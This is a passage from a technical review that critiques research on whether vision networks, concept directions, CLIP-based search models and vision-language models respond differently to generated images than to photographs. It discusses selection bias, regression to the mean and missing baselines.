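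Medium blur reduced the number of activated units about as much as text-guided generation did, with effect sizes (r) of 0.212 and 0.199. P-values are a poor way to compare these two effects. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn against inferring that two effects differ from separate tests of each, because a p-value also depends on the amount and spread of the data.

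For annotated objects, the 95% confidence interval for the mean drop is 0.62 to 0.87 with text-guided images and 0.12 to 0.25 with medium blur, so a blur of this strength can't account for the whole drop with text-guided images.

The controls also make it unlikely that file format is the main cause of the drop on text-guided images. Sen Sarma and colleagues don't say how they saved the generated images. If they used a lossless format, those images lacked the JPEG artifacts that the photographs probably had. Further compression raised activations a little, so missing artifacts might lower them. But even fairly heavy compression, at quality 70, changed the activations on annotated objects by only 0.07, about a tenth of that drop.

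### A count that cannot favour the generated image

Suppose a photograph activates units 3, 19 and 40, and its generated partner activates units 19, 27, 51 and 60. Hypothesis 3 covers only the units that the photograph activates, which excludes 27, 51 and 60, so the count is three for the photograph and one for the generated image. Counting all the units gives three for the photograph and four for the generated image.

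With this rule, the generated image's count can equal the photograph's but never exceed it. The test discards ties, so the photograph has the higher count in every remaining pair, and r must be 1.000 whatever the images are. JPEG compression and both levels of blur also gave 1.000. The small p-values, such as 1.8 × 10⁻⁵³ for text-guided images, reflect only the number of untied pairs.

Hypothesis 1 uses the same threshold without this restriction. In about 161 of the 402 pairs that differed, the text-guided image activated more units than the photograph did.

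The underlying counts are more informative than the test. Each photograph activated 0.803 units on average, for about 637 activations over the whole set. Text-guided images preserved 7% of these, structure-guided images 20% and JPEG copies 60%. A second photograph might not have done much better than the generated images. On average, about ten photographs activated each unit. If those ten all belonged to one scene class of average size, which has 79 photographs, another photograph from the class would activate the unit about 12% of the time. This estimate is crude, because units and classes vary and a unit may respond to several classes, but it shows that a figure of 7% can't be interpreted without a baseline of real photographs.

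### Regression to the mean

Selecting on the photograph also distorts the test of hypothesis 2 when relevance is defined by activation. Across all 64 units, only about one in 80 unit-photograph combinations reaches the threshold. A photograph reaches it partly because it shows the right object and partly because details such as the angle or lighting happen to suit the unit. Another image of the same object is unlikely to share all of those details, so its activation will usually be closer to the unit's average (regression to the mean).

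The size of the effect depends on how closely the two images' activations follow each other. Suppose a unit has the same average m and the same spread on both sets of images, and that the correlation within pairs is ρ. If the photograph's activation is x, and the relation is roughly linear, the expected activation on the partner is

m + ρ(x − m),

which is lower than x by (1 − ρ)(x − m). Take a unit with an average of 1 and a photograph that raises it to 6. At a correlation of 0.9, the partner's expected activation is 5.5. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 3.5. In both cases generated images activate the unit exactly as much as photographs do on average, yet a test restricted to the strongest photographs finds a large drop.

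Makin and Orban de Xivry describe the same mistake in neuroscience. Researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment, then find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. This pattern can appear in pure noise, because each neuron's group depends partly on chance.

JPEG compression raised the activations of confirmed units by 0.07 when Sen Sarma and colleagues chose cases by annotation, but lowered them by 0.41 when they chose cases by activation. With the latter selection, the original image produced the higher activation in 68% of pairs. The units and the image files were the same, so the choice of cases must have reversed the result.

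A JPEG copy shows the same scene as the photograph, so its activations should follow the photograph's closely. A text-guided image shows a different room, so its activations probably correlate much less with the photograph's, which would make the drop much larger. The drop of 2.66 for text-guided images is therefore not good evidence that generation lowers activations, even though it is more than six times the JPEG figure.

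Regression may not explain the whole difference, because generated images might also weaken strong responses, as a gain below 1 would. Selecting the cases where the generated image, rather than the photograph, activated a unit most strongly would help separate the two explanations. A gain below 1 would then tend to make the photographs' activations higher still, while regression would make them lower. The researchers report no such test. They also didn't use separate photographs to select the cases, which would have avoided the regression.

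### Units called suppressed

The count of suppressed units uses every image pair, so it has no selection of this kind, but its definition of suppression is loose. Sen Sarma and colleagues set no minimum drop and do not test units individually. The smallest drop they count is 0.000066, so any positive difference in the means appears to be enough.

If generated images had no systematic effect, each unit's mean would be about as likely to fall as to rise, and around 32 of the 64 units would count as suppressed. If the units varied independently, the standard deviation of that count would be 4.

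| Photographs and network | Generator | Text-guided | Structure-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN2012, InceptionV3 | Stable Diffusion | 42 | 53 |
| ADE20K, ResNet50V2 | Stable Diffusion | 38 | 37 |
| ADE20K, ResNet50V2 | FLUX.1 | 34 | 31 |

The lower two rows show the researchers' repeats of the experiment with 1,370 photographs from ADE20K (another annotated collection) and a different network. The FLUX counts are what chance would give. The counts of 37 and 38 are less than two standard deviations above 32, and the count of 42 is two and a half standard deviations above it.

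Only the count of 53 looks far outside the range of chance, at more than five standard deviations from 32, but that calculation treats the units as independent. They aren't, because they share inputs, and a change to those inputs can move many units together. JPEG compression left only 12 units with a lower mean, five standard deviations from 32 in the opposite direction. So a count about as extreme as 53 can arise from a small change unrelated to generation.

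In the ResNet50V2 rows, the number of suppressed units expected by chance may be somewhat below 32, because a unit that no image activates has a drop of zero and can't count as suppressed. Unit 10 has the same drop, 0.000066, with both Stable Diffusion and FLUX, probably because it responds weakly to one or two photographs and to nothing else. Dalal and colleagues left out units that no image activated in their earlier work with the same kind of network.

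That may also help explain why, in the repeats, the generated images lowered the means of most of the 20 units with confirmed labels but of no more than half of the other 44. Among the 20 labelled units, Stable Diffusion's images lowered the means of 17 with text guidance and 15 with structure guidance, and FLUX's images lowered 15 and 14. Among the other 44, the counts were 21 and 22 for Stable Diffusion and 19 and 17 for FLUX. Either the generated images mainly affect units that respond to recognisable objects, or the 44 include many silent units, whose means could not fall.

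### Scenes that do not match

The text-guided prompt always describes an "interior", although half of the SUN2012 classes are outdoors. Prompting for a realistic photo of a skyscraper interior could well produce a lobby or an office. The prompt also lists the objects in the original photograph, which may make the image more like a street view, but that list conflicts with the word "interior".

This could have a large effect on the results, because many of the labelled units respond to outdoor scenes. Five of the 25 confirmed labels mention skyscrapers, four mention snowy mountains and three are for cars. All 12 of these units would be expected to respond less if the generator drew the inside of a building. Sen Sarma and colleagues don't report the results by scene class, so we can't tell whether the drop also occurs in kitchens and bedrooms, where the prompt makes sense.

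Even a sensible prompt that lists the objects in a scene doesn't specify details such as how large a car is or whether it is half hidden behind a bus. Image generators also tend to omit some items from long lists, and the researchers don't report checking whether the labelled objects appeared in the images. They do list differences in style, lighting and composition as a topic for future work.

The structure-guided images avoid most of these problems because their prompt doesn't contain the word "interior" and they keep the layout of the photograph. But they have visible distortions, especially when the original is small. A small object in a small photograph may occupy only a few positions in the latent, and the denoising steps can easily garble it. Sen Sarma and colleagues accept that these distortions may lower activations.

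Structure-guided images showed a smaller drop than text-guided images on ADE20K but a larger one on SUN2012. If the scenes' content were the only cause, the drop should be smaller for structure-guided images on both datasets. Distortion of low-resolution photographs could explain the SUN2012 result, but the researchers don't separate the results by image size.

The experiment also doesn't compare two different photographs. Photographs of two real kitchens with the same annotated objects would give different activations, but nobody knows how different. The JPEG and blur controls don't measure this difference because a degraded copy shows the same kitchen.

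### Lower activations on annotated objects

The strongest finding comes from the version of hypothesis 2 that selects cases by annotation. For example, it compares a toilet unit's activation on each photograph whose object list includes a toilet with the same unit's activation on the paired generated image. The annotators didn't know how the units would respond, so the selection doesn't directly favour photographs with unusually high activations. The effect has the same direction in all six comparisons.

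| Photographs and network | Generator | Text-guided: pairs favouring the photograph | r | Structure-guided: pairs favouring the photograph | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN2012, InceptionV3 | Stable Diffusion | 65.7% | 0.423 | 74.0% | 0.664 |
| ADE20K, ResNet50V2 | Stable Diffusion | 71.8% | 0.568 | 53.6% | 0.186 |
| ADE20K, ResNet50V2 | FLUX.1 | 69.2% | 0.523 | 57.2% | 0.211 |

The structure-guided effects on ADE20K are about as large as the effect of medium blur on SUN2012 (r = 0.205). The ADE20K experiments had no blur control, so a loss of sharpness might be enough to explain these effects.

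The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The text-guided comparison on SUN2012 has 890 pairs from only 793 photographs, because one photograph can supply a pair for each unit whose label it matches. A photograph of a street with cars, for example, can supply three. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this inflating the units of analysis, because measurements from one subject aren't independent. But even if the 890 pairs carried only as much information as 178 independent ones, the mean drop of 0.74 would still be about five standard errors from zero.

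Leaving out activations of zero may have made the drop look smaller than it is. The mild-blur comparison kept 967 pairs, so the photograph activated the unit above zero in at least that many. Text-guided generation kept only 890, so in at least 77 cases the unit responded to the photograph but did not respond to the generated image. The filter removed these cases, all of which support the hypothesis. It also removed any cases with the opposite pattern, and the researchers don't say how many there were.

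Some selection bias remains, because the labels came from activations on these same 793 photographs. A unit got the label "desk" because photographs with desks happened to activate it strongly in this set, and new photographs of desks might activate it a little less. The check on Google Images reduces this problem, since a label that fitted only by luck would usually have failed there. But the check was lenient, because pictures of other labels activated most of the confirmed units more than half the time, and confirmation required only 80%.

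The result therefore supports only the claim that, in these two networks, units with confirmed labels usually respond less to generated scenes of this kind than to the photographs that supplied the object lists. Wrong content could explain the drop for text-guided images, and distortion could explain it for structure-guided ones, so the result doesn't show that traces of generation are the cause. Differences in image content may also explain why this result conflicts with the one for the output units of ImageNet classifiers. Kopf and colleagues asked for a close-up of one object, while Sen Sarma and colleagues asked for a whole room in which the same object is one of many.

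It is also uncertain whether the units' responses are scaled down or lowered by a fixed amount. With text-guided images, the average drop on annotated objects was 0.74, but only one of the 25 confirmed units had a mean drop above 0.5 over all 793 pairs. The loss seems to be concentrated on images of the labelled object, which suggests scaling. But many of these units already output zero for most unrelated images, so a fixed reduction applied before the limit at zero would produce much the same pattern.

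A unit's label would be wrong only if the order of its responses to different objects changed. To detect such a change, the researchers would have to compare the unit's responses to generated images of different objects. They had the data, since the 793 text-guided images cover all ten scene classes, but they report only differences within pairs. If generated offices excited the toilet unit more than generated bathrooms did, the test of hypothesis 2 would show only the drop in the unit's response to toilets.

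## Concept directions computed from generated images

A vision model may represent a concept such as stripes through many units, none of which responds only to stripes. A concept direction combines the responses of all the units in a layer, so it can show whether the overall pattern is the same for photographs and generated images, unlike tests of single units such as those on the scene classifiers.

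The simplest way to compute one is the difference of means:

1. Run images of the concept through the network and record every unit's activation in one layer. A layer with 512 channels gives 512 numbers per image.
2. Average these numbers over the images to get a vector m₁.
3. Do the same with control images to get m₀.
4. Subtract, which gives the concept direction v = m₁ − m₀.

Researchers compare the direction from real images, vᵣ, with the direction from generated ones, v_g, using cosine similarity:

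cos = (vᵣ · v_g) / (‖vᵣ‖ ‖v_g‖).

The similarity is 1 if both sets of images raise and lower the same units in the same proportions, and 0 if the two directions are perpendicular. A gain shared by all units changes only the length of v_g, so it doesn't affect the similarity. As with scores for single units, offsets cancel only if the control images are also generated. Otherwise the offsets become part of v_g and can rotate it. If the offsets together formed a vector perpendicular to the true direction and equal to it in length, the similarity would fall to 0.71.

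A direction v can also be used to score how much the concept matters to a class. Let gₖ be the rate at which the class's output rises with the activation of unit k. If v has length 1, then s = Σ vₖgₖ is the rate at which the output rises along v. TCAV, the original method, calculates s for many images of the class and reports the share for which it is positive. A later version, Visual-TCAV, estimates how much the concept contributes to the class's output, so its score also depends on the size of the effect.

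### Real and generated directions for 41 concepts

Bianchi, Campi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, compared directions for 41 concepts, including textures such as "waffled", materials such as leather, and objects such as steeples. They generated images from fixed prompts with Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and GPT-Image-1. They describe GPT-Image-1 as a multimodal language model, so its results are not direct evidence about diffusion models. They computed the directions from two late layers in each of four ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50-V2, Inception-V3, ConvNeXt and VGG-16).

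With Visual-TCAV, the average similarity between concept directions computed from real and generated images was 0.54 for both Flux and GPT-Image-1, and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Similarity differed greatly between concepts.

| Concept | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waffled | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Steeple | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Cloister | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
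| Chequered | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Cast iron | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Fin | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

A waffled surface looks much the same wherever it appears, but a fin can belong to a goldfish, a shark or a diver. Such ambiguity also lowered accuracy in the tests by Marwood and colleagues. According to *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training* (2024), generated images are worse than photographs for training classifiers mainly because generators can't produce some concepts at all.

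Traces of generation common to all of a generator's images can't easily explain the range in the table. Flux's cloisters and chequered patterns would both contain them, yet the cloisters match real images at 0.85 and the chequered patterns at only 0.22.

### The highest and lowest similarity to expect

Even two sets of real images of the same concept give slightly different directions, so a similarity of 1 is not achievable. Bianchi and colleagues compared directions from pairs of subsets of each concept's images and found that the directions agreed more when the subsets were larger.

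*Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models* (Campi, De Santis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, reports this ceiling, the agreement between sets of real images, as 0.94 for "honeycombed", 0.93 for "taxi sign" and 0.89 for "newspaper". In the later study, the similarity between real and generated directions was 0.71 to 0.87 for "honeycombed" and 0.59 to 0.70 for "newspaper", depending on the generator. The comparison is rough because the ceiling comes from a different experiment. Still, if ceilings near 0.9 are typical, chance differences between samples explain only a small part of the gap between 0.54 and 1.

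The similarity to expect between unrelated concepts is harder to estimate. Two random directions in a layer of 512 channels have a similarity close to zero, but directions for unrelated concepts may be more similar. If both use the same control images, both point away from the average control, which makes them more alike. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) shows that a direction can also depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of images without the concept. A similarity of 0.54 would be good evidence of a shared concept if real fins and generated steeples scored 0.1, but weak evidence if they scored 0.4. Measuring mismatched pairs like this one would supply the missing baseline.

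### Low variety in generated sets

Bianchi and colleagues found that directions from generated images agree with each other more closely than directions from real images do, at every subset size. They interpret this as a sign that the generators don't capture the full diversity of a concept. CLIP's representations of whole images are also more similar within a concept when the images are generated. The average similarity was 0.74 for real images, 0.86 for Flux, 0.88 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-Image-1.

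The effect of variety on a direction follows from how averages behave. Let d be the length of the true direction, and let V be the variance of the concept images around their mean, summed over all units. The mean of n images misses the true mean by an error whose expected squared length is V/n. In a layer with many units, the errors of two independent samples are roughly perpendicular to each other and to the true direction. If the control mean is known exactly, the expected similarity between the two samples' directions is then about

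d² / (d² + V/n).

In the invented example below, d is 1, and V is 10 for the real images and 4 for the less varied generated ones.

| Images per sample | Agreement between real samples | Agreement between generated samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Generated images vary less than real ones, so a direction computed from them stabilizes with fewer images, but this doesn't make it more accurate. If the generated images have the same mean as the real ones, both sets give the same direction despite the difference in variety. The direction is wrong only if the means differ, as they would if every generated picture of glass showed a wine glass while the real images also included windows and bottles.

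High agreement among generated samples can come from a larger d as well as from low variety, because the formula gives a higher value when d is larger. d grows if the generated images differ more from the controls, which may happen because they show the concept more clearly or because they share an offset that the control photographs lack. The CLIP figures are better evidence of low variety because they come from comparing images directly, without controls, though images with the same style would also score as similar.

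Adamkiewicz and colleagues found a similar narrowing in newer generators when they used generated images to train classifiers. The two studies of concept directions may show the same trend. On the 32 concepts they share, the average similarity to real directions was 0.69 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the earlier study and 0.61 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 in the later one. But the earlier study excluded images with errors or artefacts, which could explain some of the difference.

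### The source of the real images

The real images came from ImageNet, two collections of textures and materials, and search engines. Bianchi and colleagues report similarities for each concept, and the average similarity differs by source.

| Source of the real images | Concepts | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Describable Textures Dataset | 13 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
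| Flickr Material Database | 10 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Search engines | 8 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Concepts whose real images came from search engines have the lowest average for all three generators, so part of the gap may come from peculiarities of those images. For example, a search for "cast iron" may return mostly product pictures on white backgrounds, and the "real" direction would then partly represent a white background. A generator that showed a cast-iron pan on a stove would score badly even if its picture were perfectly realistic.

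The sources also cover different kinds of concept, so the table can't isolate the effect of the source. All ten ImageNet concepts are objects, people or places, while the search-engine concepts include "fin" and "cast iron". Separating the effect of the source from that of the concept would require real images of the same concept from two sources. If the directions from ImageNet fins and search-engine fins agreed no better than 0.5, a generated set that scored 0.5 would be no worse than a second real set.

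Campi and colleagues conclude that generated images work particularly well for simpler concepts such as textures. The later results don't clearly support this, because images from Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 matched ImageNet's objects better than they matched the textures.

### How the direction is computed

The original TCAV method trains a linear classifier to separate the concept images from the controls and uses the classifier's weights as the direction, instead of subtracting means. With this method, the average similarity between directions computed from real and generated images was lower, at 0.44 for Flux, 0.45 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.53 for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

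*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde et al., 2025) offers a likely reason why concept directions computed from generated images can differ from those computed from photographs. The classifier weights that define a direction reflect whatever helps to separate images with the concept from images without it, including signals unrelated to the concept. Suppose one unit responds to both stripes and bright light, and a second responds only to bright light. Subtracting the second unit from the first removes the effect of the light, so the classifier gives the second unit a negative weight, even though stripes don't affect it. If the light varies less in the generated images, the subtraction helps less and the weight shrinks. The direction therefore changes even though the network responds to stripes exactly as before.

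Pahde et al. propose pattern-based directions, which capture how the activations change with the concept. For a concept that is either present or absent, this is the difference between the mean activations with and without it, which would be zero for the second unit in both cases. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that directions for the same concept stay consistent across training sets of different sizes, especially if they are pattern-based. So low variety in the images can make classifier-based directions less similar even when it leaves the mean response unchanged.

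### Lower importance scores in mostly the same order

Bianchi and colleagues also used the Visual-TCAV score to measure how much each concept mattered to a related ImageNet class, such as stripes to "zebra". Replacing a direction computed from real photographs with one computed from generated images changed the score by an average of 0.039 for Flux, 0.043 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.041 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Each of these changes is more than half the average score with directions from real photographs, which was 0.071.

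Most of the changes were decreases. The average score fell to 0.043 for Flux, 0.032 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.039 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is 45% to 61% of its value with real images. A partial match between the generated and real directions would produce this result. If a generated direction has a similarity of 0.55 to the real one, and its remaining component has no effect on the class, a step of fixed length along it moves only 0.55 as far along the real direction, and the score falls to about 55% of its value with real images.

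TCAV measures only how often the effect is positive, so this kind of drop shouldn't affect it much. Its average score was about the same for real images (0.65) as for images from Flux (0.70), GPT-Image-1 (0.67) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (0.65).

As with the output units, scores can be identical even when the directions within the layer differ. Suppose a layer has three units and only the first affects the class. If the real direction is (1, 1, 0) and the generated one is (1, 0, 1), their cosine similarity is only 0.5, but both have the same effect on the class, so they get the same score.

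The order of the scores matters most for finding out what a class depends on. Across the 41 concepts, the correlation between real and generated Visual-TCAV scores was 0.77 for Flux, 0.79 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. For each generator, the generated and real images gave the same most important concept in ten of the 13 classes that have more than one concept. Picking at random would give a match in about five. The table shows the scores for two concepts in each of four classes.

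| Class | Concepts | Real images | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | Honeycombed / meshed | 0.193 / 0.130 | 0.156 / 0.106 | 0.110 / 0.025 | 0.193 / 0.028 |
| Zebra | Striped / tattoo | 0.195 / 0.028 | 0.111 / 0.012 | 0.089 / 0.009 | 0.033 / 0.040 |
| Waffle iron | Cast iron / waffled | 0.130 / 0.098 | 0.041 / 0.060 | 0.028 / 0.061 | 0.027 / 0.095 |
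| Tench (a fish) | Fin / grandfather | 0.055 / 0.036 | 0.002 / 0.013 | 0.002 / 0.023 | 0.006 / 0.017 |

For the tench class, whose ImageNet photographs often show an angler holding the fish, "fin" scores higher than "grandfather" when the concept directions come from real photographs, but lower when they come from generated images. All three generators reverse the order for tench and for waffle irons, the two classes whose leading concepts, "fin" and "cast iron", have directions that match worst between real and generated images. These reversals are less certain than they look, because the leading concept's margin in the scores from real photographs is smaller than the variation in those scores across networks and layers. For zebras, stripes lead tattoos by a much larger margin, and only Stable Diffusion 3.5 reverses that order.

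### Scores after removing the concept

Bianchi and colleagues also used GPT-Image-1 to remove the concept from photographs of the class, such as the steeple from a picture of a church, and then recalculated the importance scores. Removing the concept changed the scores by an average of 0.031 when the concept directions came from real photographs, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 when they came from generated images.

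Most of that difference disappears when the change is expressed as a percentage of the original score, because the directions from generated images started with lower scores. Removal changed the average score by about 44% for directions from real images, 37% for Flux, and 41% for both GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The edits appear to work. Larger changes in the real directions' scores tended to accompany larger drops in the probability the network assigned to the class (rank correlation 0.66). But the edited pictures are also generated images, and an edit that left the concept in place might have changed the scores too.

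### Fine-tuning on a few real images

Campi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a generator on a few real images of a concept improves the concept direction computed from its images. They label the method "DB", probably short for DreamBooth, a technique that Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced for teaching a generator a new subject from typically three to five pictures. Over 34 concepts, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the average similarity between real-image and generated-image directions from 0.69 to 0.78. Two newer models, Stable Diffusion XL and its Turbo version, averaged 0.69 and 0.70 without fine-tuning.

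| Concept | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pen | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Striped | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Spotted | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Fin | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Cast iron | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Steeple | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Fine-tuning closed about 40% of the gap if the ceiling is about 0.92, the average agreement between real sets for the three concepts where it is known. Pen, striped, spotted, crystalline, grass and fin account for roughly two-thirds of the total gain. Five concepts got worse, steeples most of all, perhaps because fine-tuning on a handful of pictures narrowed a set that already matched well.

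The result for pens helps explain the original mismatch. DreamBooth, as usually applied to Stable Diffusion, retrains the denoising network and leaves the decoder unchanged. The tuned generator's pictures would then carry the same decoder marks as before, yet the direction computed from them matches the real one almost as closely as the ceiling allows. So decoder marks can't have caused most of the gap for pens. The likely causes are the content and style of the pictures, or texture from the denoising network.

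Fine-tuning may also fit the generator to the peculiarities of one set of pictures, such as its backgrounds and lighting, so a higher similarity to that set need not mean a better match to photographs of pens in general. The gain would be even weaker evidence of a better match if the pictures used for fine-tuning also contributed to the real direction. Anyone with five photographs of a pen can compute a direction from those alone, so fine-tuning is worth the effort only if the generated images give a better one.

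## Image encoders and vision-language models

Bianchi and colleagues computed concept directions from images, but some models can also supply a direction from words. CLIP, the model whose text encoder steers Stable Diffusion, represents images and captions in one space. In one common version, the image encoder produces a vector h of 1,024 numbers. A learned matrix P maps it to 768 numbers, which the model scales to length 1:

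e = Ph / ‖Ph‖.

The text encoder turns a caption into a vector t, also of length 1, and the score for how well the two match is their cosine similarity,

s = t · e = Σ tᵢeᵢ.

Each eᵢ is the activation of a unit, and the weights come from the caption. A search engine built on such a model returns the images with the highest s.

A vision-language model such as LLaVA connects an image encoder to a language model so it can answer questions about a picture. A projection module converts the encoder's output into a series of vectors called image tokens, in the same format as the vectors for words. The language model then processes the image tokens along with the question.

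### Generated images in search results

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Relevance Bias*, tested whether search models prefer generated images. They started from Flickr30k and MSCOCO, two photo collections with five captions per photograph, and made a generated partner for each photograph:

1. GPT-3.5 merged the five captions into one description.
2. Stable Diffusion XL generated several images from the description, using different random seeds.
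3. A CLIP-type model compared these images with the photograph, and the researchers kept the most similar one.

The last step raised the average similarity between partners from 0.53 to 0.65. The researchers then mixed equal numbers of photographs and generated images and searched the mixture using the original captions. The table shows how often the matching photograph and the matching generated image came first. For the remaining captions, a different image came first.

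| Model | Flickr30k: photograph first (%) | Flickr30k: generated first (%) | MSCOCO: photograph first (%) | MSCOCO: generated first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSE | 26.4 | 32.0 | 19.3 | 22.1 |
| NAAF | 21.9 | 27.8 | 17.3 | 17.5 |
| ViLT | 28.6 | 32.7 | 26.6 | 29.9 |
| ALIGN | 35.8 | 41.6 | 30.7 | 34.8 |
| BEIT-3 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 34.9 | 34.6 |
| FLAVA | 8.9 | 61.3 | 20.5 | 44.1 |

FLAVA is strongly biased toward generated images. When it ranked one of the two matching images first, that image was the generated one 87% of the time on Flickr30k and 68% on MSCOCO. For the other five models, the figure was between 50% and 56%. If the score differences within pairs are normally distributed, 54% corresponds to an average advantage for generated images of about a tenth of their standard deviation. BEIT-3 ranked generated images and photographs first about equally often, but on Flickr30k slightly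 more generated images than photographs reached its top three.

VSE and NAAF learned to match images with captions from photographs alone, so exposure to generated images during that training can't explain their preference for them. But when Xu and colleagues replaced some of VSE's training photographs with generated images, the preference grew with the share replaced. Encoders trained on recent web collections may therefore behave differently from these older models.

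### Whether generated images fit their captions better

Generated images might rank higher than photographs simply because they match their captions more closely, since a generator starts from the caption and a photograph usually contains things that its captions don't mention. Xu and colleagues checked this in two ways.

They first searched the photographs and the generated images separately. If generated images were easier to match with their own captions, searches among them should have been more successful. ALIGN and BEIT-3 did slightly worse on generated images in both collections. FLAVA also did worse on them in MSCOCO but better in Flickr30k, where its preference for generated images was strongest, so a closer match between those images and their captions may explain part of that preference.

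Searching photographs and generated images separately can't reveal an offset or gain in similarity scores shared by all the generated images, because it doesn't change their ranking. Suppose a caption scores 0.30 with its own photograph and 0.20 with another, and 0.33 and 0.22 with the generated versions of those photographs. The correct image ranks first in each collection, but when the collections are mixed, the generated image ranks above the photograph. Content alone could cause such a gain, because a picture that shows little beyond what the caption mentions has less content to move its vector away from the caption's.

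In the second check, five people looked at a caption and both images and chose the more relevant image. On Flickr30k they preferred the photograph in 46% of cases and the generated image in 14%, and considered the two equal in the rest. The results for MSCOCO were similar. The generated images evidently omit or distort some of what the captions describe, so they probably don't rank higher because they fit the captions better. But people may ignore a cluttered background that lowers a photograph's score in the model.

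*Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) found that CLIP's scores partly separate generated images from photographs even when the captions don't match the images, so a better fit to the right caption can't explain the separation. However, the comparison used ImageNet photographs and GenImage's generated images, which also differ in file format and size.

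Xu and colleagues didn't test photographs after an autoencoder round trip, which would have shown whether the decoder's marks alone raise an image's rank.

### The claim that encoders add information

Xu and colleagues argue that generated images cause the encoder to add information to their vectors, which raises their scores. The argument rests on a version of VSE that they trained to remove the preference. For a caption C with a photograph I_r and a generated partner I_g, they calculated

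Δs = s(C, I_g) − s(C, I_r).

The training loss included Δs, the generated image's score minus the photograph's, with probability β whenever Δs was positive, so the model learned to lower the generated image's score relative to the photograph's. With β at 50%, the preference for generated images almost disappeared. At 100%, photographs ranked far above generated images.

Xu and colleagues then calculated p = r_new − r_old for each generated image, where r_old and r_new are its vectors in the original and retrained models. The p vectors clustered even when the images showed very different things. On Flickr30k, photographs had ranked first about 10% less often than generated images. After they subtracted p from the photographs' vectors in the original VSE, photographs ranked first about 18% more often, although they still reached the top three and top five slightly less often. They conclude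 that −p is the added information, and suggest that it may resemble a watermark.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the retraining nearly guarantees it. Retraining lowered the generated images' scores with their captions, so t·p must usually be negative. Subtracting p from a photograph's vector therefore usually raises its score, from t·r to t·r − t·p. Adding any other vector that raises scores would have had the same effect, whether or not generated images contain that vector. A more direct test would check whether the difference between a generated image and its photograph in the original model points along −p.

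The clustering has a similar weakness. Retraining may have moved the vectors of all images, including photographs, in much the same direction, and Xu and colleagues don't report p separately for photographs.

### Cleaner and less documentary images

In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) measured shifts in CLIP's vectors more directly. A language model described 428 photographs, and four generators, including Imagen 3 and FLUX, each made an image from every description, which gave 1,712 pairs of real and generated images.

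To measure a property such as sharpness, the researchers subtracted the vector for a text about blurry detail from the vector for one about sharp detail, which gave a direction v. An image's score is v·e, where e is the image's vector. For each of 168 properties, they divided the average change in score from photograph to generated image by the standard deviation of the changes.

| Text-defined property | Average change, in standard deviations |
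|---|---|
| Panning shot with a streaked background | +1.03 |
| Clean low-light rendering | +0.90 |
| Clean framing | +0.83 |
| Documentary look | −0.69 |
| Instant-film texture | −0.71 |

If the changes follow a bell curve, about 85% of the generated images score higher than their corresponding photographs on the first property. Willi and colleagues see a general shift towards a polished look, much as Marwood and colleagues saw in Stable Diffusion's default images. This shift could raise a generated image's score with many captions at once, but the increase would reflect style and composition as well as any traces of generation.

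A direction defined by text to distinguish generated from real images can also respond to whether a real image is a photograph. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026), real paintings, illustrations, screenshots and other non-photographic images scored 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations higher on such a direction than real photographs did.

CLIP separates human paintings from generated ones, and fine detail is probably not the main cause. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) found that the two groups separate along the directions in which CLIP's image vectors vary most, with no training to tell them apart. The separation survived conversion to greyscale, cropping and severe shrinking, which removes fine texture.

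Asperti also moved generated paintings far along these directions by changing each pixel by less than 5% of the brightness range, so CLIP can react strongly to changes that people barely notice. But he optimised those changes to have this effect, and the traces a generator leaves in its images may not have it.

### More errors about generated images

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects or attributes that an image doesn't show, an error known as hallucination. *AIGCs Confuse AI Too* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared these errors on photographs and generated images. GPT-4V captioned each photograph, and GPT-3.5 corrected the caption using human annotations and shortened it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then made several images from the caption. The researchers discarded images in which a segmentation tool found extra or missing objects, then selected from the rest based on similarity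 to the photograph and fit to the caption.

One of their two benchmarks, POPE, asks 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present in one of 500 images. All five models they tested were less accurate on generated images, by between 0.6 and 8.1 percentage points. They also answered "yes" less often. (One figure has mPLUG-Owl falling from 93% to 53%, but its other scores suggest a misprint for 93%.)

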